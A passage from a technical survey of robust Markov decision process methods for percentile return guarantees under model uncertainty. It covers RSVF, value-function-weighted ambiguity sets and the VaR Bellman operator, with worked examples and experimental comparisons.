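The population model describes a pest species that grows by some factor each period, up to the carrying capacity. A land manager sees a noisy count, grouped into 20 levels, and decides whether to pay for a treatment that slows the growth. RSVF again gave the tightest safe bounds. Russel and Petrik report that in the 2018 version of this experiment, its bounds were almost twice as tight as the credible ball's.

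Like the credible and Hoeffding balls, RSVF never failed in either problem, so its bounds were still lower than they needed to be.

The error in these experiments is the absolute difference between the computed bound and the true return of the best policy for the true model. A method can have a smaller error because it finds a better policy or because it puts a tighter bound on a similar one. The experiments therefore show that RSVF produces higher safe return bounds, but not how much of the gain is in actual return.

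### Where the remaining slack comes from

Russel and Petrik attribute the remaining slack to the union bound, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity. As with the credible ball, the union bound widens the margin for each state-action pair. With the population model's 40 pairs and δ = 10%, it raises the margin for a normal error from 1.28 to 2.81 standard deviations. Behzadian and colleagues later wrote that a construction that depends on the union bound is impractical when there are many states and actions.

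Rectangularity can make the bound even more conservative, because it adds up the margins from different states. As a rough illustration, suppose that 20 states contribute independently to the uncertainty in the return, each with a standard deviation of 1. The return then has a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47, so an exact 90% guarantee is 5.7 below the mean. Subtracting 2.81 for every state gives a bound 56 below the mean, nearly ten times as far. The stricter quantile contributes a factor of 2.2, and adding the margins as if every error were unfavourable contributes a factor of 4.5. A bound more than twelve standard deviations below the mean would never fail in 100 repetitions.

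RSVF divides δ by the number of state-action pairs, but the lemma requires the one-step bound only for the actions the policy takes, so dividing by the number of states would be enough. In the illustration, this would reduce the margin for each state only from 2.81 to 2.58, still leaving a bound about nine times as far from the mean as the exact one.

The approximate construction matters when the collection contains several value functions. Early guesses stay in the collection even if they differ greatly from the final v̂, so the ball has to touch their half-spaces too. The ball may then extend well past the boundary for v̂, which lowers the bound below g(v̂). Petrik and Russell suggest trying shapes other than L1 balls and sets that are not rectangular.

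The same construction can be used for exploration, where an agent plans for the best case in the set instead of the worst so that it will try actions it knows little about. Russel, Gu and Petrik did this in *Robust Exploration with Tight Bayesian Plausibility Sets*, and their method outperformed other optimistic algorithms. They concluded that assuming rectangularity made the agent too optimistic. Posterior sampling, in which the agent plans with one complete model drawn from the posterior, avoids this assumption.

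### The reviewers' objections

The published reviews of Petrik and Russell's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, were favourable overall, but the reviewers found the algorithm hard to follow without the appendix and wanted an analysis of how tight its bounds are. One considered the test problems too basic. In the meta-review, which summarizes the conference's assessment, the theoretical contribution was judged significant and the experiments adequate, but the paper difficult to read.

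One reviewer objected that RSVF did worse than the unsafe mean model on every task. The error measure makes this almost inevitable, because a deliberately low estimate will usually be further from the true value than a central one. But the reviewer also asked for problems in which planning with the mean model leads to bad decisions, and the experiments include no clear example.

The same reviewer asked why a planner with an accurate prior should use a robust method instead of choosing the policy with the best average return over the posterior. The two objectives can lead to different decisions, as they did for the machine's owner with an offer of 3.2. The average also gives a stakeholder no lower bound for deciding whether to deploy the policy or collect more data, and optimizing it over a list of sampled models is NP-hard too.

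The objection that the guarantee depends on the prior is harder to answer, since a distribution-free ball does not have this weakness. The one-step tests drew the true transition probabilities from the prior, so the prior was correct by design. That was not the case in RiverSwim, and RSVF still never failed, but its bounds were so loose that even a poor prior might not have caused failures. Tighter bounds leave less room for error in the prior.

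Petrik and Russell did not measure computing time, explaining that their methods are meant for problems where data are the main constraint. The computation can still be substantial. The population model needs 40 linear programs in every round, one for each state-action pair. After 100 rounds, each program has to solve for up to 100 vectors with 20 entries each. Russel and Petrik's slides list the extra computation as the method's only drawback.

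Later experiments have not settled how well RSVF performs. Lobo and colleagues tested the credible balls from the 2019 paper but not RSVF itself. RSVF constructs credible sets only when it falls back on credible balls, although the paper by Lobo and colleagues discusses it alongside methods that reshape credible regions and says that these methods still construct credible sets.

### A fitted set serves one policy

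A smaller set can lose the flexibility of a credible region, as in the repair firm's case. Petrik and Russell's theorem for credible balls covers the robust value functions of all policies at once, whereas their theorem for RSVF covers only the policy the algorithm returns. Another policy can have a different value function, and the fitted set may not intersect the half-space for that function.

In the example with the posterior Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), a set containing only the vector (0.407, 0.305, 0.288) gives an exact 90% bound for a policy that values only the third next state. For a policy that values only the first, the same set gives a worst-case value of 0.407, but there is only a 21% posterior probability that the first state's true probability is that high. The bound is therefore probably false, and a reader could not tell this from the set alone.

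A planner who changes the rewards or the discount factor therefore has to fit the set again. The planner also cannot use the fitted set to compare the new policy with the one already in use. RSVF built the set around the errors that would lower the new policy's return, so a low return for the old policy over this set is not evidence that the old policy is worse.

The planner can still reuse the posterior samples. To optimize for new rewards, it can run RSVF on them again. To evaluate an existing policy, it does not need an ambiguity set. It can compute the policy's return in each sampled model and take the lower δ-quantile, which also avoids the slack from rectangularity and the union bound.

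## Reshaping credible regions along the value function, 2019 to 2021

RSVF gets tighter bounds by not requiring its ambiguity sets to contain the true model, so its only guarantee is for the policy it returns. Behzadian and colleagues instead built sets that still contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, but are narrow in the directions that lower the planner's return and wide in the others. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) had already proposed this idea in a workshop paper, *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*.

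### The span of a set

For a given state-action pair, let z be the vector that lists, for each next state, the reward for that transition plus the discounted value of the state. If the transition probabilities are p, the action is worth p·z. The span of an ambiguity set along z is

max of (p₁ − p₂)·z over all p₁ and p₂ in the set,

which is the gap between the highest and lowest worth of the action over the set.

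Let y* be the best achievable percentile and ρ̂ the optimal worst-case return over a rectangular set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ below one half, Behzadian and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ y* − ρ̂ ≤ (largest span over all state-action pairs) / (1 − γ),

where each z comes from the robust value function v̂. If the true model is in the set, then one ordinary Bellman update of v̂ exceeds the robust update by at most the largest span. The excess recurs in every later period with a further discount, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). So with probability 1 − δ, no policy has a true return above ρ̂ plus this amount, and y* cannot be higher either.

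The bound is loose. For the machine with p between 0.741 and 1, the span is 0.259 × 0.9 × 3.00, or 0.70, so the theorem allows a loss of 7.0. The actual loss is zero, because the worst-case return of 3.00 equals the VaR. The theorem is more useful for identifying wasteful sets.

The volume of an ambiguity set is a poor guide to how much the set lowers the worst case. Suppose z = (10, 4, 0). Changing the probabilities by any multiple of (2, −5, 3) leaves p·z unchanged, so a set can extend far in that direction without lowering the worst case. Moving probability from the first state to the third reduces p·z by 10 per unit, so even a thin set lowers the worst case if it extends in that direction.

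### Weighted balls

Behzadian and colleagues change the shape of a ball by giving each next state i a weight w_i. If q = p − p̄ is the deviation from the posterior mean, the weighted L1 ball contains the vectors p with Σ w_i|q_i| ≤ ψ. The weighted L∞ ball limits the largest w_i|q_i| instead of the sum. A higher weight keeps a state's probability closer to its mean.

The entries of q sum to zero, so subtracting a constant λ from every entry of z does not change q·z. For the L1 ball this gives

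|q·z| ≤ Σ w_i|q_i| · |z_i − λ|/w_i ≤ ψ · max |z_i − λ|/w_i,

and the span is at most twice the right-hand side. Doubling all the weights and ψ leaves the ball unchanged, so Behzadian and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the squared weights to sum to 1. The maximum is then smallest when all the ratios are equal:

- for an L1 ball, w_i is proportional to |z_i − λ|, with λ halfway between the highest and lowest z;
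- for an L∞ ball, a sum replaces the maximum, and w_i is proportional to |z_i − λ|^(1/3), with λ the median of z.

The pseudocode in the 2021 paper appears to reverse these formulas because it labels each case by the dual norm, which is the norm used in the bound. The proofs and the workshop paper match the version given here.

For z = (10, 4, 0), the L1 formula uses λ = 5. The distances from λ are 5, 1 and 5, and dividing by √51 gives weights of 0.70, 0.14 and 0.70. The L∞ formula uses λ = 4, so the distances are 6, 0 and 4. Their cube roots are 1.82, 0 and 1.59, which scale to weights of 0.75, 0 and 0.66. Because the second weight is zero, the L∞ ball places no direct limit on the second state's probability.

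The choice of λ matters. If z takes only two values, every entry is equally far from the midpoint, so the L1 weights are all equal and the ball keeps its shape. This happens in the earlier Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example. Behzadian and colleagues also tested a cone program that optimizes λ along with the weights and whose solution sets λ to the average of z. The program minimizes a tighter bound on the span for a fixed ψ, but it gave a lower guaranteed return than the simple formula in all five of their test problems.

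### The algorithm

The full procedure is:

1. Solve the MDP for the posterior mean model and compute z for every state-action pair.
2. Compute the weights from z.
3. Set each ball's radius ψ from posterior samples, as for the ordinary credible ball but with weighted distances.
4. Solve the robust MDP with the resulting balls.

Step 3 is necessary because the new weights change which models lie in the ball. With equal weights of 0.58, moving a probability of 0.1 from the first state to either the second or the third gives a distance of 0.115. With the new L1 weights, the distance is 0.084 for the move to the second state and 0.140 for the move to the third. A ball of radius 0.12 would now exclude the move to the third state, which is the more harmful error, although the data have not made it any less plausible. The guaranteed return would rise, but the ball might no longer contain the true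 model with the required probability. Behzadian and colleagues know of no tractable way to optimize the weights while enforcing containment, so they use the fixed scale as a rough substitute and correct the ball's size afterwards.

The value function from step 1 is only a guess at the robust value function, which will differ from it. A bad guess makes the ball less efficient but still valid, so one pass is enough, and RSVF's repeated refitting and final test are unnecessary.

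The worst case over a reshaped set also remains fast to compute. With equal weights, it is found by taking probability from the best states first. With unequal weights, the reduction in expected value from each shift in probability has to be compared with the weighted distance that the shift uses up. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, solve this by starting with a ball of radius zero and tracking the worst case as the radius grows. Their method takes time nearly proportional to the number of states, whereas the worst-case time of a general linear-programming solver grows with roughly the fourth power of that number.

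### The experiments

Behzadian and colleagues compared guaranteed returns in five problems. Besides RiverSwim, machine replacement, pest control and inventory management, they used cart-pole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, with its continuous states grouped into 200 cells. The loss is the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return under the mean model, divided by the size of the latter. A loss of zero may be out of reach, because the best percentile is usually below the return under the mean model. At δ = 5%, the losses for L1 balls were:

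| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimized | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The geometric mean improvement across the five problems is a factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian version and 1.6 in the frequentist one. The Bayesian figure depends heavily on cart-pole, where the returns in the paper's appendix imply losses of 0.66 and 0.26 instead of 0.77 and 0.12. With the appendix returns for all five problems, the Bayesian factor is 2.3.

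A more serious weakness is that each Bayesian set came from only 20 posterior samples, according to the appendix. RiverSwim has 12 state-action pairs, so each ball needs to contain the true vector with probability 99.6%. A ball that reaches the farthest of 20 samples contains it with a probability of only about 95%, and the probability that all 12 balls contain their true vectors is about 56%. The workshop experiments used 10,000 posterior samples and showed gains in the same direction. At 95% confidence, optimizing the L1 weights raised the guaranteed return from 295 to 419 in the inventory problem and from 2,278 to 21,591 in RiverSwim.

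Behzadian and colleagues attribute the higher guarantees to both better policies and tighter bounds. Lobo and colleagues tested the policies themselves and found that optimized L1 weights raised the 5% quantile of return from 370 to 454 in the inventory problem, but only from 67.3 to 67.9 in RiverSwim. Reshaping therefore seems mainly to tighten the bound in RiverSwim. The reshaped sets generally did worse than Lobo and colleagues' own VaR update.

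### Frequentist bounds for weighted sets

A frequentist planner cannot set the size from posterior samples, so Behzadian and colleagues derive two inequalities. For n observations of a state-action pair, a weighted L∞ ball is large enough if

2SA · Σ exp(−2ψ²n / w_i²) ≤ δ,

with the sum over next states. This is Hoeffding's inequality for each probability separately, followed by a union bound. For a weighted L1 ball with the weights sorted from largest to smallest, the condition is

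2SA · Σ 2^(S−i) exp(−ψ²n / (2w_i²)) ≤ δ,

with i running from 1 to S − 1. The factor 2^(S−i) counts the groups of states in which state i has the largest weight. Neither condition gives a formula for ψ, but the left-hand sides fall as ψ rises, so the planner can find ψ by repeatedly halving an interval.

Both inequalities hold for weights fixed in advance. If the planner computes the weights from the same observations, the shape of the ball depends on the errors the ball is supposed to cover. The planner must therefore choose the weights on one data set and the size on another. The Bayesian version does not need this split, because its guarantee is conditional on the data. Later work on conformal prediction has the same two stages. For example, *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) trains the shape of a set to reduce the loss from the final decision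 and sets its size by calibration.

The first term of the L1 inequality alone requires ψ to be at least w₁, the largest weight, times the radius of the ordinary distribution-free ball. Every vector in the ordinary ball has a weighted distance of at most that product, so the weighted set contains the ordinary ball. Reweighting therefore cannot explain the frequentist L1 gains in RiverSwim and machine replacement.

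A possible explanation is the treatment of impossible transitions. Behzadian and colleagues exclude these in preprocessing when they optimize the weights. If they did not also exclude them from the sets with equal weights, nature could send the system to states it can never reach, and some of the Bayesian gain may also come from this difference.

The L∞ inequality has no 2^S term. With 50 states, two actions, 100 observations of a pair and δ = 5%, the L∞ ball with equal weights allows an error of 0.25 in each probability, while the L1 ball allows a shift of 0.46 to a single state. The L∞ ball is therefore better when only one state is bad, but it allows the probabilities of several bad states to rise at once. Russel and colleagues found that L∞ sets could do better than L1 sets for a single update with next-state values of (0, 0, 0, 0, −5).

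### What reshaping can recover

With L1 weights equal to |z_i − λ|, before scaling, the worst case is at most ψ below the mean, and ψ is a quantile of

Σ |z_i − λ| · |q_i|.

The actual error in the action's worth is the same sum without the absolute values. Reweighting therefore accounts for how much each state matters but not for errors that cancel. One example is an action with 50 possible next states, values evenly spaced from 0 to 10, and a Dirichlet posterior with all parameters equal to 2. By a normal approximation, the 95% guarantee is about 2.7 below the mean for the ball with equal weights and 1.6 below for the reweighted ball. The exact 5% quantile is only 0.5 below the mean.

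Reshaping also keeps the union bound over state-action pairs and the rectangular worst case, which adds up the margins from different states. In return, the simultaneous guarantee still holds, so the planner can evaluate an existing policy or change the rewards without building new sets. The bounds may be loose for a policy that depends on the states with low weights, but they remain valid.

The reweighted ball cannot reach the exact quantile because of its shape, not because it has to contain the true vector with probability 1 − α. Let g be the level that p·z reaches with posterior probability 1 − α, and take the set of all probability vectors with p·z ≥ g. This half-space contains the true vector with probability 1 − α, so it is a credible region, and its worst case is exactly g. A ball centred on the posterior mean cannot take that shape, however the planner weights the states. Gupta's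 theorem, which Lobo and colleagues adapt to MDPs, says that every credible region is eventually too large in some direction. The half-space is consistent with this because it is very large in directions that do not lower p·z. But it is exact for only one z, which depends on the robust value function, so a planner who wants to use the half-space faces the same circular dependence as RSVF.

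## Percentile Bellman updates without an explicit set, 2023 to 2026

Lobo and colleagues avoid the circular dependence between the set and the value function by recomputing the quantile in every Bellman update. Their planner works with posterior samples and never constructs an ambiguity set.

### The VaR Bellman operator

For a state-action pair, let z again be the vector that lists, for each next state, the reward for that transition plus the discounted value of the state. The VaR Bellman operator maps a guess v at the value function to

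(Tv)(s) = max over a of VaR_α[p(s, a)·z],

where VaR_α is the lower α-quantile over the posterior for p(s, a).

Suppose a state has two actions, A and B. Each earns a reward of 1 and leads to one of three next states, whose current values are 10, 4 and 0. The discount factor is 0.9, α is 20%, and the planner has five posterior samples.

| Sample | A: next-state probabilities | A: expected next value | B: next-state probabilities | B: expected next value |
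|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 | 7.0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 6.6 |

The quantile is the second-lowest value, because at least four of the five samples must be at or above it. It is 6.2 for A and 6.0 for B, so the planner chooses A, and the state's new value is 1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.58.

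A planner with credible balls would choose B. The smallest L1 ball around the mean that contains four of the five samples has radius 0.44 for A and 0.28 for B. The worst expected next values in these balls are 4.08 for A and 4.76 for B, so the state's new value is 5.28. Sample 3 determines the size of A's ball, although it is one of the better models for the planner. The quantile depends only on how the samples rank by value, not on how far they are from the mean.

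The full algorithm is ordinary value iteration with this update:

1. Draw M complete models from the posterior and set v to zero.
2. For each state-action pair, compute p·z in every sampled model and take the α-quantile.
3. Set each state's value to the highest quantile among its actions, and record that action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same samples until the values stop changing by more than a chosen tolerance.

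One pass takes on the order of S²AM operations, or about 10 million for 50 states, five actions and 800 samples. Unlike RSVF, the algorithm does not solve any linear programs.

Lobo and colleagues also tested a version that treats the posterior as normal. It replaces the quantile with the mean of p·z minus Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations. This applies Delage and Mannor's formula for Gaussian rewards to a single update. A normal distribution gives some weight to negative probabilities, so the convergence proof for the exact operator does not strictly cover this version.

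### Convergence and the lower bound

The operator is a contraction because raising the value of any next state never lowers the quantile, and adding a constant c to every next state's value raises the quantile by exactly γc. If two value functions u and v differ by at most c in every state, then v ≤ u + c, so Tv ≤ Tu + γc. The same argument works with u and v exchanged, so each update reduces the largest difference to at most γ times its previous size. Value iteration therefore converges to the same solution from any starting point, a guarantee that RSVF lacks.

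The lower bound follows from the lemma that RSVF also uses. Let v̂ be the solution for a policy with one fixed action per state. In each state, the quantile is at most the true value of p*·z with probability at least 1 − α. With α = δ/S, this holds in all S states at once with probability at least 1 − δ, by the union bound. When it does, v̂ does not exceed the policy's true value function in any state. Averaging v̂ over the starting distribution therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's VaR, and therefore on the best achievable percentile.

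This guarantee applies to each policy separately, but it is more convenient than RSVF's because the planner can evaluate any other fixed policy by running the same updates on the same samples, without the maximum over actions. The proof does not cover randomized policies, which can have a higher percentile than any fixed policy.

No credible region can give a higher one-step bound at the same level. If a set 𝒫 contains p* with probability at least 1 − α, then

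min over p in 𝒫 of p·z ≤ p*·z

with at least that probability, and VaR_α[p*·z] is by definition the highest level for which this is true. Since this holds for every z, repeated updates keep the order, and the robust value function from credible regions is never above the one from the VaR operator. RSVF's finished balls satisfy the same inequality at their own v̂, so its value function cannot be higher either.

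The result compares guarantees, not policies. A planner with a higher guaranteed return may still have chosen a policy with a lower true percentile.

Lobo and colleagues also bound how far the guarantee can fall below the best percentile. The loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest gap, over all state-action pairs, between the quantiles of p·z at levels 1 − (1 − δ)/S and δ/S. With a single state, both levels equal δ and the loss is zero. With 50 states and δ = 5%, the levels are 98.1% and 0.1%, and the two quantiles of a normal posterior are 5.2 standard deviations apart. At γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times the largest gap. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of observations N grows.

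Estimating quantiles this far into the tail takes many posterior samples. The paper's formula for the number required is ln(2/ζ)/(2η²ε²), where ε is the acceptable error, ζ is the probability of exceeding it and η is the posterior density at the quantile. For a normal posterior, α = 0.1% and an error of a tenth of a standard deviation with 95% confidence, this gives about 16 million samples. The formula is very conservative, and standard large-sample theory gives about 34,000.

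### The set implied by the operator

The VaR operator is equivalent to a robust Bellman operator whose set for each state-action pair is the half-space of probability vectors described earlier,

{p : p·z ≥ VaR_α[p(s, a)·z]}.

The boundary of each half-space moves whenever the value function changes. Once the algorithm has converged to a value function v̂, the planner can fix the half-spaces at v̂. The returned policy is then optimal for an ordinary robust MDP with these rectangular ambiguity sets.

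Since each half-space is itself a large credible region, the statement by Lobo and colleagues that their sets are smaller than credible regions needs some care. It applies in the limit of a large sample to the intersection of the half-spaces for all value functions, which becomes Gupta's ellipsoid of radius Φ⁻¹(1 − α). Any credible region then extends further in some direction, by a factor of at least

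√χ²(S−1) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α),

where χ²(S−1) is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. One sentence in the paper states this ratio the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.

With 50 states, the factor is 4.95 at α = 5% but only 2.99 at α = 0.1%, the level the union bound requires for δ = 5%. The factor grows in proportion to √S only if α stays fixed, but α must fall as the number of states rises for the guarantee to hold.

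### The experiments

Lobo and colleagues tested the policies, not the tightness of their bounds, again using the δ-quantile of return over held-out posterior samples. The soft-robust method in the comparison maximizes the average return over the sampled models, so it does not use δ and gives no lower bound. The two population problems are versions of a pest-control model with 50 states and five actions, with 80 sampled models for training in the small version and 800 in the full one. At δ = 5% the results were:

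| Problem | VaR operator | Credible ball | Reshaped ball | Soft-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 68.54 | 67.27 | 67.9 | 61.79 |
| Inventory | 457.95 | 369.67 | 454.1 | 460.6 |
| Population (small) | −3102 | −5615 | −5290 | −3647 |
| Population | −4577 | −6013 | −5408 | −6933 |

The VaR operator beat both L1 balls in every problem, although its lead over the reshaped ball was under 1% in RiverSwim and inventory. The soft-robust policy did slightly better than the VaR operator in inventory and much worse in the full population problem.

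The soft-robust method did better when the planner asked for less certainty. It had the highest quantile in two of the four problems at δ = 15% and in all four at δ = 30%. At δ = 30%, its quantile was 165 in RiverSwim, against 100 for the VaR operator, and −1565 in the full population problem, against −1850. Lobo and colleagues suggest that maximizing the average works well when the planner needs little robustness. The VaR operator's extra caution probably contributes too, since it applies a low quantile in every state even if the planner would accept a 30% chance of failure overall. Even the ordinary credible ball, at 109, beat the VaR operator in RiverSwim at δ = 30%, though the difference was within the reported uncertainty.

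The reported intervals also understate the real uncertainty. The training sets for each problem were overlapping selections from one pool of posterior samples, so the intervals do not measure how the results would vary with new data. In the inventory problem, the guarantee at δ = 5% requires α = 0.17%, but each training set had only 80 models, and the lowest of 80 samples is on average at about the 1.2% quantile. These experiments therefore cannot confirm the theoretical guarantee.

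### A quantile at every step

The percentile criterion takes one quantile of the whole return, while the VaR operator takes a quantile in every state and feeds the result into the next update. The two can differ in either direction, as a two-stage process shows. Each stage earns 10 under most models but 0 under a bad model, which has a posterior probability of 4% independently in each stage. Ignoring discounting, the total is 20 with probability 92.16%, 10 with 7.68% and 0 with 0.16%, so its 5% VaR is 10.

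Taking the 5% quantile at each stage excludes the bad model both times and gives a total bound of 20, which is false with probability 7.84%. The union bound lowers α to 2.5% per stage, which makes the quantile at each stage 0 and the total bound 0. This bound is valid, but it protects against two bad models at once, which the planner did not ask for.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, consider every risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the return and never falls when the return rises, a class that includes VaR, CVaR and the mean. They prove that, for a fixed but unknown model, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation over states in general. This holds even if the transition probabilities in different states are independent under the posterior.

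The proof first shows that, for a Bellman equation to hold, discounting the return must scale the risk measure by the same factor, and the risk measure of a sum of independent quantities must equal the sum of their risk measures. CVaR fails the second requirement because independent errors partly cancel. For two independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the 5% CVaR of the sum is 2.92 below the mean, but the two separate CVaRs are 4.13 below in total. The entropic risk measure, −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)] for a return X, meets the second requirement but fails the first because discounting changes its effective risk aversion θ.

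The mean meets both requirements but still does not satisfy a Bellman equation when the model is fixed, because the same unknown probability affects the return at every visit. In the machine example, the mean return is 6.27, but it would be 5.50, the return under the mean model, if p were redrawn every period. Benyamine and colleagues prove that with redrawing, the mean satisfies a Bellman equation, but VaR and CVaR still do not.

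So no choice of α can make the VaR operator an exact method for the percentile criterion in general. The theorem does not rule out other approaches, such as adding information to the state. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) does this for the randomness of outcomes in a single MDP. The planner tracks a risk level along with the state and divides it among the next states. For example, if two next states are equally likely, a 5% risk level can become 10% in one and zero in the other. The resulting Bellman equation is exact for the quantile of the total reward. It does not carry over directly to model uncertainty, because the division depends on transition probabilities that are now unknown, and moving to the next state does not fully reveal which model is true.

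### Other risk measures over the posterior

Another line of work treats the quantile or tail average at each step as the objective itself. In a Bayesian risk MDP, the planner applies a risk measure to the posterior in every Bellman update. *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) uses VaR or CVaR for this and proves that the VaR update is a contraction, as Lobo and colleagues also do. It focuses on learning as data arrive, and its error bound shrinks with the inverse cube root of the number of observations, N. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a faster rate for CVaR. The risk-averse value is on average below the true value, by a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

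Replacing VaR with CVaR in the update makes the bound only slightly more conservative at the levels a percentile guarantee requires. CVaR is never above VaR, so the bound remains valid with α = δ/S. For a normal posterior, the CVaR margin below the mean is 25% larger than the VaR margin at α = 5% but only 9% larger at α = 0.1%. However, estimating CVaR from posterior samples introduces bias. With a single sample, the estimate is that sample's value, which on average equals the posterior mean rather than the tail average. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* uses the randomness in small samples to encourage exploration.

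Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, add a second risk measure for the randomness of outcomes. In their example, a policymaker cares about the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. The policymaker can compute that average under each candidate distribution and take the mean of the worst half of the results. Merging the two uncertainties into one distribution would instead give the average income of the poorest 5% under the policymaker's overall beliefs. Han and colleagues derive a Bellman equation for repeated use of both measures and prove that their algorithm converges to a near-optimal policy. They require coherent risk measures, which include CVaR but not VaR.

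*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) also measures both kinds of risk. It lets the policy adapt to the posterior as new data update it, but the planner must then solve for every posterior that might arise as well as every state.

Few of these methods control the percentile of the whole return. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) comes closer by applying a coherent risk measure once, to the loss of the complete policy. Bellman equations usually do not hold for this objective, so the method searches over policies directly.

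For problems too large for a table of values, Lobo and colleagues sketch, but do not test, a version that trains a neural network to predict each action's value. The training target is the α-quantile, over the sampled models, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Their printed formula takes the maximum over next actions outside the average over next states, which would force the same action in every next state. The VaR operator takes the maximum inside the average.

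*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several value networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. An earlier method, SAC-N, takes the lowest prediction for each action separately, while this one builds a set for the values of all actions together, so it can account for errors that the actions share. The networks' disagreement is not a calibrated posterior, so the worst case over such a set does not give a percentile guarantee.

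### Errors that are linked across states

The VaR operator also ignores links between states, which Lobo and colleagues name as its main limitation. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives the example of a drone whose movements at every location depend on the same wind. Each posterior sample of the complete model would include this link, but the operator ranks the samples separately for each state-action pair. The quantile at one location may therefore come from a model with a north wind and the quantile at the next from a model with a south wind. The union bound remains valid for linked errors, so the guarantee holds, but the policy guards against a combination of winds that cannot occur.

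Rectangular sets are also too conservative when errors are independent, as in the earlier example with 20 contributions to the return. A single ellipsoid of radius 1.28 for all 20 errors would give the exact 90% guarantee there, because the states would share one error budget.

*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a shared budget of this kind for the average reward per period. With two states and one action, its set contains the transition models Q that satisfy

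μ(1) D(Q′(1) ‖ Q(1)) + μ(2) D(Q′(2) ‖ Q(2)) ≤ ρ,

where Q′ is the estimated model, D is relative entropy, μ(i) is the share of time spent in state i and ρ is the total budget. A large error in one state leaves less room for error in the other. The set is convex, but finding the worst model in it is not a convex problem, because the long-run share of time in each state depends on Q in a complicated way.

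In an r-rectangular ambiguity set, r underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities, and nature chooses each factor independently. Grand-Clément proves that merely evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, even with one factor, which contradicts the original papers' claim that planners could solve these problems efficiently. The problem becomes tractable if each row of the transition matrix is a known mixture of a few unknown probability vectors. The planner can then add a state for each unknown vector, which makes the larger problem rectangular.

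*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result also does not apply when one Lp ball limits the errors in all states together, and gives an efficient method for evaluating a policy over such a set. Finding the best policy can still be much harder. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a problem where evaluation takes polynomial time but optimization is NP-hard. The objective has strict local optima, so a gradient method can stop at a poor policy.

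*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that even finding a policy within ε of the optimum is NP-hard for any ε below γ²/(2(2 − γ)) when rectangular transitions are combined with a finite list of cost vectors that link the states. At γ = 0.9 this threshold is 0.37, in a construction where the cost per step is at most about 1.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows how to turn any learning algorithm with sublinear regret into an optimal robust policy when only the long-run average reward matters. Sublinear regret means that the reward lost while learning, averaged over time, falls to zero. The algorithm therefore eventually does as well as if it had known the true model, whichever model in the set that is, so links between states no longer matter. The argument fails in a discounted problem because the early losses count.

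A planner can also keep the links by working with whole sampled models. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) does this for problems with a fixed number of periods. For each period and state, it weights each sampled model by how likely it is to have led to that state under the current policy, then picks the action with the best weighted value, using each model's own predictions for later periods. This improves the policy one decision at a time but may stop at a local optimum, and it optimizes the average return rather than the percentile.

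### Certifying a finished policy

Checking a policy that the planner has already chosen avoids the difficulty that linked errors cause in optimization. Schnitzer and colleagues learn a policy from one group of sampled environments and test it on another. They bound the probability that its performance in a new environment falls below a stated level. The guarantee concerns the whole return, so it needs no union bound over states, and the number of environments required does not depend on the size of the model. The environments come from an unknown real distribution, such as the weather on different days, and they must estimate each one from trajectories. Their theory accounts for the errors from both sampling the environments and estimating them.

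The calculation is simpler with posterior samples, because the planner knows each sampled model exactly. Suppose the planner evaluates a finished policy on N new samples and reports the lowest return as a lower bound. The bound is too high for a 95% guarantee only if all N samples miss the worst 5% of models, which happens with probability 0.95^N. With 90 samples this probability is below 1%, regardless of the number of states in the MDP. With 1,000 samples, the planner can discard about the 34 lowest returns and report the next lowest with the same confidence.

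This check does not improve the policy, but the planner can look for a better one by running the VaR operator at several values of α, including values well above δ/S, and testing each resulting policy. Testing ten policies on the same new samples requires lowering the failure probability for each to 0.1%, which raises the minimum number of samples from 90 to 135.

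## What changes when the reward is uncertain

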